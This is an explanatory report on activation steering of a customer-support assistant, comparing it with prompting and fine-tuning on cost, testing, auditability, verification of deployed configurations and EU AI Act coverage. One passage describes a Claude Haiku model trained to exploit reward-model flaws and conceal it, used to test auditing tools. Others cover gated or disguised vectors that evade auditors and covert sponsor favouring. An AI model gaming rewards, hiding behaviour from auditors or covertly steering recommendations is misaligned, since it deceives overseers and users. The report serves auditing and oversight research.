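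LoRAs and prompt edits also limit how much of the cache can be reused. A LoRA changes the keys and values from the first layer it affects onward, so each LoRA needs its own cached copy of the instruction. Editing a prompt invalidates everything cached after the first changed token, which is a good reason to add the line about uncertainty at the end of the system prompt.

Clearing a vector's effect from the cache halfway through a conversation means having the model read the conversation again. For 2,000 tokens, this takes at most 32 trillion operations, or less than a tenth of a second at the speed assumed above.

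### Measured delays

Delays depend on the software as well as the amount of computation. Jin and colleagues timed several methods on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, using one A100 GPU, one request at a time and answers of 128 tokens. The last column gives the total time for a whole answer, calculated from their figures.

| Method | Reading the prompt | Each new token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
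| No steering | 57 ms | 57.2 ms | 7.4 s |
| Difference of means | 60 ms | 57.0 ms | 7.4 s |
| HyperSteer | 182 ms | 57.9 ms | 7.6 s |
| FLAS | 94 ms | 79.5 ms | 10.3 s |

A fixed vector caused no measurable delay. HyperSteer made reading the prompt 3.2 times slower, but this added only about an eighth of a second before the answer started. FLAS slowed that step less, but it runs its network three times for every new token and made the whole answer 39% slower. HyperSteer needs more memory, because its network has 9.2 billion parameters, about as many as the model it steers, while FLAS's network is far smaller. Jin and colleagues expect better code to cut the delay per token to around 20% on this model, but they haven't shown this yet.

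These measurements may not apply to a busy server. With one request at a time, a GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and has spare arithmetic capacity. Servers normally process many requests together, which uses up that capacity, so FLAS's extra computation could cause a larger relative slowdown. A fixed vector needs so little arithmetic that it should hardly slow the server even then.

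*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for another steering method, AUSteer. It rescales at most 100 individual entries of the model's activations, chosen because they are consistently higher or consistently lower on good answers than on bad ones. With the same Gemma model on an H100 GPU, again one request at a time, each question took 0.45 seconds without steering, 0.46 with AUSteer and 0.50 with Inference-Time Intervention. None of the methods needed more memory than the unsteered model.

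Steering methods that check each token before accepting it are slower. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, scale the cached keys of instruction tokens to make the model attend to them more. For each new token, the model computes probabilities first without steering and then with it. The steered choice is accepted only if its unsteered probability was at least half that of the most likely token. Otherwise, the method halves the number of steered layers and tries again, which can require six extra attempts in a 32-layer model.

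Most tokens don't need any of this. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.2, no other token could pass the test, so the model skips steering. With this shortcut, the method lowered the throughput of Llama-3.1-8B by about 16% and added about 20% to the time per token. It also ranks the layers once before each answer, so the relative slowdown is greater for short answers. The support company might accept this overhead for protection against garbled answers, but a prompt would add much less.

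### Computing and training the change

Preparing a contrastive vector only requires the model to read the examples. For 300 pairs with 100 tokens per text, it would read 60,000 tokens, which takes about 960 trillion operations, or two seconds at the assumed speed. Fine-tuning all the weights with three passes over 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would process 1.5 million tokens. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as reading, so the total would be about 72,000 trillion operations, which is 75 times as many but would still take only a few minutes.

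Memory is a bigger obstacle. With a standard optimizer, full fine-tuning needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for this model, so it won't fit on a single 80 GB GPU. LoRA avoids most of this memory use because it freezes the original weights.

Trained steering vectors also take little compute. Training ReFT-r1 takes about 666 trillion operations per concept, according to a figure Jin and colleagues take from the HyperSteer paper. The 8-billion-parameter assistant would do as much arithmetic by reading its 300-token instruction 139 times. HyperSteer and FLAS skip this training for each new concept, but their networks must be trained first, and Jin and colleagues allowed up to 80,000 steps for FLAS. Training such a network makes sense for a provider whose customers invent new behaviors every day, but not for a company with one policy on uncertainty.

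Choosing a strength can take longer than computing the intervention. Feng and colleagues needed just under 15 minutes to process the contrasting examples for seven tasks, or about two minutes per task. A quick search for good settings on 100 validation questions took around five minutes for one task. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy was 61.0% with the quick search, 61.3% with a full search and 56.0% without steering. The best strengths ranged from 8 to 100, and the best number of steered entries from 2 to 100, so the company would have to repeat the search for each new behavior.

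### How many examples each method needs

Examples can cost more than computing if people have to write them. Feng and colleagues used up to 1,000 contrasting pairs per task, though 300 to 500 worked about as well. Ong and colleagues used about 50 per behavior. A prompt needs no examples, but Jin and colleagues point out that AxBench had a stronger model write a tailored prompt for each concept, and that latency figures leave out this setup work. The extra work is small, and an employee could write the prompt instead.

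When Yang and colleagues limited each method to 24 labelled answers per concept, they repeated the test with five different random selections. These are the average gains in SteerScope's overall score:

| Method | Gain, 2B model | Gain, 9B model | Variation between selections, 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.79 | 1.06 | 0 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
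| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The last column gives the typical standard deviation for a concept when only the choice of examples changes. For difference of means on the smaller model, this is larger than the average gain, so a company with 24 examples could get a useful vector or a useless one by luck. Full fine-tuning varied the most. HyperSteer's result on the larger model is impressive, but its network had already been trained on other concepts, so it didn't learn from 24 examples alone.

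The support company could have a language model write its examples, as Yang and colleagues did, but someone who knows the refund rules would have to check which answers should be doubted. That work is much the same whether the examples are used to make a steering vector or train a LoRA.

### The cost of checking

Once the vector exists, the company has to find out what else it changes. Ong and colleagues tested each vector on 96 prompts with 20 answers to each, for a total of 1,920 answers. Scoring the roughly 128,000 answers from each model on all 67 behaviors took about 8.6 million judgments per model.

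Judging took less compute because the judge model generated no text. It processed each answer once, together with a description of the behavior, and the score was computed from the probabilities it assigned to the possible ratings. Each of the six sets of prompts still needed 12 to 17 GPU-hours to generate the answers and about 18 to judge them, for a total of 180 to 210 GPU-hours per model, or around three per vector.

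Testing the vector takes three GPU-hours, thousands of times longer than computing it. Replacing an uncached 300-token instruction with steering would save the company about the same amount of GPU time over a million requests, and less if the instruction were cached. So for an operator with modest traffic, most of the computing that steering requires is for testing.

Steering isn't expensive in absolute terms, though. A few GPU-hours probably cost less than a day of an employee's time, and testing also takes employees' time. Each of the 67 behaviors had its own scoring guide with a worked example for every rating, and two people reviewed 116 of the judge's examples for the three most subjective behaviors. The support company would also need Telugu speakers to check that the judge can recognize appropriate doubt in Telugu. At two minutes per answer, reviewing 200 answers would take one person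 almost seven hours per language.

A company could reduce testing in two ways. The first is to forecast side effects with Ong and colleagues' method, which needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers. Testing one vector directly takes about as many, so the forecast doesn't reduce the work for a company with a single vector, but it could help a company choosing among dozens. The second is to run the full tests only at the strength the company plans to use. With four answers per prompt, that takes 384 steered answers and 384 unsteered ones for comparison, and the company could reuse the unsteered answers for later changes.

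### Whether prompting and fine-tuning need the same checks

A new prompt or LoRA can also make the assistant less thorough or more likely to refuse, so it needs the same test of 384 answers. The company may spot a contradiction by reading the prompt before testing, but it still won't know how the model will respond. Full fine-tuning arguably needs broader tests, because it can change any weight in the model.

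Yang and colleagues gave every method the same tests. The full set has 310 items per concept at each setting: 90 written answers and 220 multiple-choice questions. They ran most steering methods at 14 strengths, but ran prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one setting. Testing one concept therefore takes 4,340 items for a typical steering method and 310 for a prompt.

Steering probably needs more trial and error than a prompt, but far less than 14 times as much. A company would normally narrow down the steering strengths with a small test first, and predicting failures from the first few tokens can shorten that search. Prompts also go through several drafts. Fine-tuning has settings to choose too, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and each new training attempt produces another model to test. An operator can also scale a LoRA up or down at runtime,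 like a steering vector.

When the company moves to a new base model, it has to repeat the tests for all three methods. It can reuse the prompt text, but must compute a new vector or train a new LoRA.

The amount of testing grows fastest when an operator offers many changes that customers can combine. Ten vectors that customers can switch on or off take up only 80 KB, but they allow 1,023 combinations besides the plain model. Testing every combination on 384 answers would take more than 390,000 answers in total. Testing each vector alone and every pair together would take about 21,000, but would miss any problem that appears only when three or more are on. Ten optional LoRAs or prompt lines would create just as many combinations.

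## What an auditor can learn about each method

Suppose the customer who complained in June about an answer from March goes to an outside auditor. The auditor wants to know which prompt, weights and steering vector produced the answer, and how each affects the assistant's behavior. How much the auditor can find out depends on the method the company used and the access it grants.

| Access | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
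|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the assistant behaves, and sometimes the prompt itself, if the model repeats it | How the assistant behaves | How the assistant behaves |
| Outputs and logs | The text in force in March | The version of the weights, the training data and the settings | The vector, layer, strength, token positions and any gate, plus the examples behind the vector |
| Full internal access | Answers with and without the text | Differences in weights and activations from the original model | Answers with and without the vector, and clues to what the vector represents |

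The entries for logs assume that the company kept good records. Steering leaves very little evidence without them. But if the company kept them, a contrastive vector is arguably easier to check than a LoRA, because the auditor can recompute it from the example pairs in seconds and compare the result with the logged file. Repeating a training run takes longer and may not produce the same weights.

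### What outputs alone can't settle

An auditor who sees only outputs can measure how often the assistant hedges, but can't be sure whether the hedging comes from the weights or from something the company adds at runtime. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) calls this the inference attribution problem and proves that it arises for rules that adjust the scores of possible next tokens.

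Suppose the assistant has written "Your deadline is" and only two tokens can follow, "definitely" and "probably". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the company wants 0.5 each. The company's runtime rule divides each token's desired probability by its original one and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the token's score. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this multiplies each token's probability by the ratio.

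| Token | Original probability | Added to the score | Multiplies the probability by | Served probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| definitely | 0.8 | ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| probably | 0.2 | ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Now suppose a second company fine-tunes its model until the model gives 0.5 and 0.5 by itself, and uses no runtime rule. Both assistants choose between the two words with the same probabilities, so the auditor can't tell them apart however many answers they collect. The general proof is the same calculation for any original distribution P and any desired distribution Q:

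P(w) · exp(ln(Q(w)/P(w))) = Q(w)

The result requires only that Q gives zero probability to any token that has zero probability under P. Softmax meets this condition because it gives every token a positive probability. The result extends from single tokens to whole answers if the company can choose a different adjustment for each context.

The proof shows that a suitable rule exists, but it doesn't show that the rule is simple. To imitate a fine-tuned model everywhere, the rule would have to contain that model's probabilities for every context, and the easiest way to get those is to run the fine-tuned model. Simple rules can leave patterns. For example, if the company always added 0.92 to the score for "probably", an auditor with the original model and access to the served probabilities would find the same shift in every context. Camargo acknowledges that token probabilities, open weights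 and timing measurements can all narrow down the explanations.

Camargo extends the result to activation steering, hidden prompts and retrieved documents only by argument. For steering, the gap is easy to fill. Adding a fixed αv after layer 13 at every token produces the same outputs as changing the weights to store αv as a constant in that layer's feed-forward block. Adila and colleagues' oracle covers the harder case, since activation changes that vary with the input can reproduce any fine-tuned model. There is no similar guarantee that a prompt can match every fine-tuned model.

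Camargo works at Bluecore Consulting, a consultancy in São Paulo, and presents no evidence that any large provider secretly steers its assistant. These facts matter little for the paper's proof, which anyone can check by hand, but more for its main worry, "probability placement", in which an assistant quietly becomes more likely to recommend a sponsor's product. An auditor could look for this by asking the assistant many times to compare brands A and B, then B and A. A consistent preference would show that the system favors one brand, but the cause could be its training data, its prompt or a runtime rule.

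Timing is a bigger obstacle to investigating the customer's complaint. An auditor who tests the assistant in June sees only its June configuration, and the company may have changed the vector or its strength several times since March without changing the model's name. Asking the assistant whether it is being steered won't help much either, because models without special training rarely detect steering.

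### Whether an auditor can read a steering vector

An auditor who has the vector can try to turn it into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this for activations, using two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the original activations.

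The descriptions often contain false details. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text named a particular source. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred across neighboring tokens. A steering vector has no neighboring tokens, so an auditor would have to rely on claims about the theme.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a model to generate examples instead of descriptions, by writing text whose activations point in the same direction as a given vector. An auditor can check each example by running it through the original model and measuring the cosine similarity between its activations and the vector, which isn't possible with a description. Even if the similarity is high,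 the auditor may still draw the wrong conclusion from the example.

Both tools were tested on steering vectors for Qwen3.6-27B. A judge model saw eight texts for each vector and chose the vector's concept from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| What the judge saw | Contrastive vectors for 334 concepts | Trained vectors for 119 behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from activation inversion | 95.8% | 83.7% |
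| Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Best matches from 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Answers from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |

Both tools did well, and neither was clearly better. But an auditor would not have a list of ten candidates that includes the right answer. The test also gives credit for finding the main concept, so a vector for hedging that also carried a preference for long answers could be identified as only a vector for hedging. For the trained vectors, reading what the steered model wrote worked as well as either tool, so an auditor who can run the assistant with the vector on should start by reading its output.

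A more serious reason for doubt is Hewitt's vector, which steers towards a different task at each of four strengths. Activation inversion and natural language autoencoders both rescale a vector to a standard length before interpreting it, so they would give the same interpretation at all four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards a third, unrelated one. An auditor who interpreted the two vectors separately wouldn't learn about the third task.

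One could object that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, and that ordinary contrastive vectors are more natural. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is an odd object too, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it. For an auditor, the objection has some merit, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues could identify almost all of their contrastive vectors, which suggests that such vectors have some stable meaning. But an operator with something to hide could still train a vector that looks harmless and has a different effect at the strength used in the product. The auditor therefore needs to know that strength and test the vector at it, together with any others in use.

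Gates are even harder to interpret. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 48 rank-1 LoRAs, each of which made the model produce certain words after a trigger. Each LoRA has one direction that detects the trigger and another that it adds to the activations, much like the w and v in Prompt Steering Replacement. When the trigger was a topic, such as Norway, 85% of the examples generated from the added direction contained a word from the hidden output, and 69% of those generated from the detecting direction named the trigger, counting only the sign of the vector that worked better. When the trigger was a three-digit code, these figures fell to 21% and 0%. An auditor might therefore find out that a gated vector makes the assistant hedge, but not that it does so only for certain order numbers.

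An operator can also make a steering vector by editing a readable description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of an activation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit to a mouse, and converted both versions back into activations. Steering with the difference between them changed the rhyme about half the time. *VERS* (2026) uses the same procedure to build a reusable vector for a small reasoning model. An auditor could learn from the edited text what the operator intended, but some of the steered rhymes were odd enough to show that the rhyme vector had other effects.

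### Testing whether a vector deserves its label

Since a reading can mislead, the auditor also has to test what the vector does. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) set out a six-step audit for this and applied it to a contrastive vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. They compared the vector with 960 other directions. A third of these were random, a third were random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most, and a third were made by rebuilding the vector after randomly swapping which answer in each pair counted as the desired one.

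Each direction was scaled to change the model's output on neutral prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. This makes the comparison fairer than giving every vector the same length, because a random vector of equal length may hardly affect the output. Random vectors had, on average, 26.5% of the real vector's effect, more than in earlier studies, possibly because of this scaling.

Directions only partly aligned with the steering vector still had most of its effect, with 73% at a cosine of about 0.3 and 85% at about 0.5. Reversing the vector reversed the effect, so direction matters. But outperforming random vectors, which is the usual test, doesn't show that this vector captures the concept in its label any better than many others would.

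The vector passed the comparison with the first two groups but narrowly failed the one with swapped pairs, where 4 of the 320 directions had a larger effect. This is weak evidence against the vector, because all four had a cosine above 0.8 with it and so pointed in similar directions.

Luo and colleagues tested a truthfulness vector on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite using 64 facts. They wrote two prompts for each fact, one in which the user had it wrong and one in which the user had it right. A truthfulness vector should improve answers to the first kind without worsening answers to the second. They scored the answers in two ways, which gave four combinations of model and scoring method. Scores improved in all four when the user was wrong, but fell in three when the user was right, as if the vector made the model contradict people in general.

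Even this result depended on the measure. In free-form answers rated by three people, DeepSeek gave mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with other users, while Qwen barely changed. All of the evidence comes from one kind of behavior and one layer per model.

The support company's auditor could copy the paired design by matching each question about a doubtful refund deadline with one whose answer is certain, such as the company's phone number. If the assistant hedges on both, the vector's label should be "doubt", not "appropriate doubt". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar check for vectors meant to improve reasoning. The auditor applies the vector to tasks on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate. If accuracy collapses, the vector is probably pushing the model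 towards a particular answer. Both tests require only the ability to switch steering on and off, not access to activations.

### Finding hidden behavior in fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuned weights, like steering vectors, are just numbers, and there are far more of them. Auditors usually compare the fine-tuned model with the original, often by computing a steering vector. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes running both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaging the difference in activations over the first five tokens. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model with this difference to exaggerate whatever the training had added. One model had learned a fondness for cats from sequences of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

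A GPT-5 agent given such results tried to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had been trained for. It did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The method works because every training example shares a theme, so the model learns a constant bias towards it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. An operator could do this for good reasons and still leave the auditor with much less to find.

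Natural language autoencoders can help with less obvious cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. With an autoencoder, the agent could find the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. The autoencoder didn't help the agent find significantly more of the individual quirks, and the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Training an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

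Other tools have similar limits. Anthropic has published a method for comparing models with different architectures, but warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of features, so someone then has to decide which ones matter.

With full access and good logs, an auditor will probably find a fixed steering vector easier to investigate than a fine-tuned model. The auditor already has the change made to the model, which they would have to extract from a fine-tuned model, and can remove it without affecting anything else. Without logs, the fine-tuned model is probably easier to investigate, because its weights still exist while the vector may be gone.

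### Steering as an audit instrument

Auditors can also steer a model themselves to find out what its decisions depend on. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviors, includes honesty vectors among its auditing tools, to push the models towards revealing those behaviors. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses steering to look for bias. The usual test for bias changes a word in the input, such as "he" to "she", and checks whether the decision changes. It can miss bias triggered by subtler cues, such as hobbies or a way of speaking.

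Their method removes explicit mentions of gender or race from the input and changes the concept inside the model:

h ← h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v is a vector for the concept, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how much of the concept the activation already contains, compared with neutral text. The auditor raises λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and fits a line to the model's decisions. If gender isn't supposed to affect those decisions, the slope should be close to zero.

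Cyberey and colleagues compared steering with the usual bias test on simulated decisions about criminal trials, credit, university admissions and medical questions. On credit, Llama-3.1-8B's ratings differed by less than 1% between men and women in the usual test, but steering showed a 5% greater tendency to rate men as bad risks. For Saul-7B, a model built for legal text, the racial gap in convictions was around 2.5% in the usual test and 20% with steering. Both methods found little bias in most of the admissions and medical tests, which suggests that steering doesn't always produce alarming results.

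These numbers are hard to interpret, partly because the race vector came from comparing African American Language with White Mainstream English and may also carry informality or other differences between the texts. The direction of the effect on convictions held for all four models with a second race vector made from a different dataset, but the size of the effect for Saul-7B fell from 20% to 5%. When the prompt stated the defendant's race outright, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, the opposite of the steering result. Both findings could be true, since a model may have learned to treat explicit mentions of race cautiously and still respond to indirect signs of it.

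In another test, the usual method's estimates of gender bias rose towards the steering estimates when the inputs contained strong indirect cues. This supports using steering to find possible bias, which the auditor should then confirm with realistic inputs. The support company's auditor could use this approach to check whether refund answers depend on a customer's dialect, though the race vector would need the same scrutiny as the company's uncertainty vector.

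### Showing which configuration ran

None of this is much use to the customer if the auditor examines the wrong vector. There are several ways to establish what was running in March, and they differ in whom the auditor has to trust.

The simplest check is to hash the files. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. If the company published its hashes in March, it can't later pass off a different vector as the original. The hashes must cover the runtime configuration as well as the weights, because a hash of the weights alone is the same whether steering is on or off. That hash would change if the company instead stored the same vector as a constant in the model.

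Camargo proposes a signed record that combines several hashes:

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

H is the hash function, θ the weights, I the runtime rules (including activation steering), S the sampling settings, C the serving code, t the time and K the key that signs the record. For steering, the runtime rules have to include the vector and all its settings. The company should also add the system prompt, which Camargo lists separately in a longer version. Each record takes about 200 bytes, so records for a million answers would take about 200 MB.

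Recording each change in a tamper-evident log makes it hard to alter past entries undetected. But the company writes the entries, and could sign a record for one configuration while running another. An auditor with full access can test for this by rerunning the March request with the logged configuration and comparing the result with the original response. This requires the original conversation and the random seed as well as the weights, so the company would have to keep customers' conversations, which would reduce their privacy.

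With attestation, the hardware provides the signature instead of the company. The server runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that measures the code and files it loads and signs the measurements with a key from the chip maker. The auditor has to trust the chip maker instead of the company. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this includes trusting the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that attestation ties the operator to particular GPUs.

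The most ambitious option is to prove the computation mathematically. In Song's system, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The system records intermediate results while the model serves customers normally, and later proves that a random sample of the steps was correct, without revealing the weights or the hidden prompts. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

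| Method | What it establishes | Whom or what the auditor trusts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The company hasn't altered the file since publishing the hash | The company, about whether it used the file | Almost nothing |
| Signed log | When the company declared each change | The company, about whether the entries are true | Storage and discipline |
| Rerunning the request | The logged configuration could have produced the answer | The stored conversation and seed | Full access and stored conversations |
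| Attestation | The server loaded the measured code and files | The chip maker | Suitable hardware |
| Proof of inference | Most of the computation matched the committed configuration | The mathematics, and the tolerance thresholds | Heavy computation for each answer |

Generating a proof still takes a lot of computation. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, generating one took about seven and a half minutes of GPU time, though checking it took about 10 milliseconds. That much GPU time may be reasonable for a handful of disputed answers, but not for every customer's question.

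A proof of this kind also protects less well against hidden steering than against a smaller model. By default, Song's guarantee applies once half of the computation, weighted by the work each step takes, is wrong. Each random sample then has at most an even chance of missing the problem, and the probability that 105 samples all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. This is very effective if a provider swaps in a smaller model, because nearly every step is wrong. A steering vector alters one addition per token, and almost every other step is still computed correctly from the altered activation. A sample might fall on that addition, but the guarantee doesn't cover so small a change. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as many samples and still wouldn't cover it.

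A hidden prompt has no such gap, because every proof opens the committed prompt in full. Song doesn't list steering vectors among the things the provider commits to. A provider could presumably declare a fixed vector by including it as a constant in the committed model, where it would count as part of the weights in the proof.

Verification shows only which configuration ran. Camargo points out that attestation can't show that a rule is fair or lawful, and neither could a perfect proof. If the company could prove that its uncertainty vector was active in March at a strength of 0.5, the auditor would know which vector to test and at what strength. To find out whether the vector made the assistant vague about a deadline it should have stated plainly, the auditor would still have to compare answers with the vector on and off.

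## Whether oversight covers changes made at runtime

An auditor can examine the support company's March vector only if somebody kept it, and companies don't reliably keep such files unless a law, a contract or an internal policy requires them to. Most existing rules apply to training a model or to using one for a sensitive purpose, so whether they cover steering depends on who applies the vector and what the assistant is for.

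### Who can steer a deployed model

Steering requires access to activations while the model runs. A developer that serves its own model has this access. So does anyone who runs an open-weight model, either for their own customers, like the support company, or as a host for other businesses. A customer of a closed service can write prompts and may be able to order fine-tuning, but can't add a steering vector unless the service offers a control for it.

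| Actor | Can it steer? | Who can test and record the change | Who relies on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Yes | The developer | Business customers, users and outside evaluators |
| Company running open weights | Yes | The company | Its customers and auditors |
| Host offering steering as a feature | Yes, and it can let customers choose settings | The host tests each control, and the customer tests its own use of it | The customer, who can't see how the control works |
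| Customer of a closed service | Usually not | The customer can only test and date the answers it gets | The customer |

Mishra and colleagues warn that a successful steering attack doesn't show that users of a closed service could cause the same harm with text. They are right about users, but the service's developer can still steer the model, and nobody outside would see it.

A customer's tests of a closed service can go out of date even if the customer changes nothing. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer whose hiring tool changes significantly in accuracy because the vendor has replaced the underlying model. Vendors usually give a new model a new version name, but they might not do so for a new steering vector.

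In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must keep documentation up to date for the businesses that build on them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these duties lists intended tasks, architecture, input and output formats, infrastructure needs and information about the training data, but not steering vectors. A developer would probably have to mention a vector that changed the model's intended tasks, but it's much less clear whether this applies to one that made answers more cautious.

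### When the EU requires a new assessment

The EU's AI Act has an explicit rule on changes after release, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Before releasing one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. In the amended text of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a change to a released system is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

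- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The definition of a substantial change doesn't mention weights, training or code, so adding a steering vector can qualify. Suppose a vendor makes its hiring tool more lenient by adding a vector it never assessed. If the vector also makes the tool less accurate for some groups of applicants, the vendor has good reason to treat the change as substantial.

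Schnurr discusses a close parallel, in which a retailer's HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in its shortlisting tool on the vendor's settings page. The tool's risks may change even though its code and training data stay the same. Schnurr leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, and proposes that official guidance cover changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the people in charge. Steering would fit easily among the examples, which include fine-tuning, revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, and changed safety thresholds, but it is not listed.

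The word "affects" leaves a lot of room for judgment, because the Act sets no numerical threshold. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. Even for a drop that large, the report leaves open the legal question of whether a new assessment is needed. According to Schnurr, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

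A new assessment may also be less demanding than it sounds. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which predates the July 2026 amendments, most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring assess their own systems without an outside body. The EU's general guide to product rules also lets a provider skip tests on anything the change doesn't affect. With a steering vector, it is hard to know what the change doesn't affect, because a single vector can alter dozens of behaviors besides the one it targets.

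A business that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then tell the business about known limitations and give it targeted technical access for testing.

### Planning for changes in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning for changes. The vendor of the hiring tool could assess a range of steering strengths before release, say from 0 to 0.5, and list the range in the instructions for use, which must include any changes determined in advance. Raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.3 would then be a planned change. Schnurr points out that this lets providers choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment.

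This arrangement suits steering well, as long as the vendor tests inside the range as well as at its ends. Hewitt's vector, which steered towards a different task at each strength, was deliberately unusual, but Cao and colleagues also saw harmful answers rise steeply between low and moderate strengths.

The Act has a separate exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That doesn't describe an employee raising α by hand. It might describe a gate that the system retrains every night on customers' conversations, but the exception would cover only the changes the provider had planned. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly notes that when online learning moves an agent's decision boundaries,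 the initial assessment never evaluated the result.

These rules will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 111 of the Act also exempts most systems already on the market by then, until somebody significantly changes their design. The vendor of an older hiring tool will therefore have a reason to call a new steering vector a setting rather than a design change.

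None of this applies to the support company. Its assistant answers questions about refunds, which is not a high-risk use, so there is no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. That would be different if the company also used the assistant to rank job applicants, because that use would make the system high-risk.

### The one-third compute threshold

The AI Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and these already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the July 2026 amendments did not defer them, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A business that modifies someone else's model may have to do the same for its modification.

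The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines give a standard approximation for that compute:

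C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running N tokens through the model takes about 2PN operations, and the threshold is a third of 6PD, or 2PD. To reach it by computing a contrastive vector, an operator would therefore have to run about as many tokens through the model as the developer trained it on.

If the developer trained the support company's 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the original compute is 7.2 × 10²³ operations and the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Computing a vector from 300 pairs of short texts takes about 9.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, so the threshold is 250 million times higher. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines use a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations for a model of this kind, which is still some 35 million times what the vector needs.

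The rules for counting compute make steering's share smaller still. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A contrastive vector updates no parameters, so its count is arguably zero. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which could include computing a vector, but the amount would remain tiny. Neither the guidelines' section on modifiers nor the annex on compute mentions steering, so how they apply to it is a matter of interpretation.

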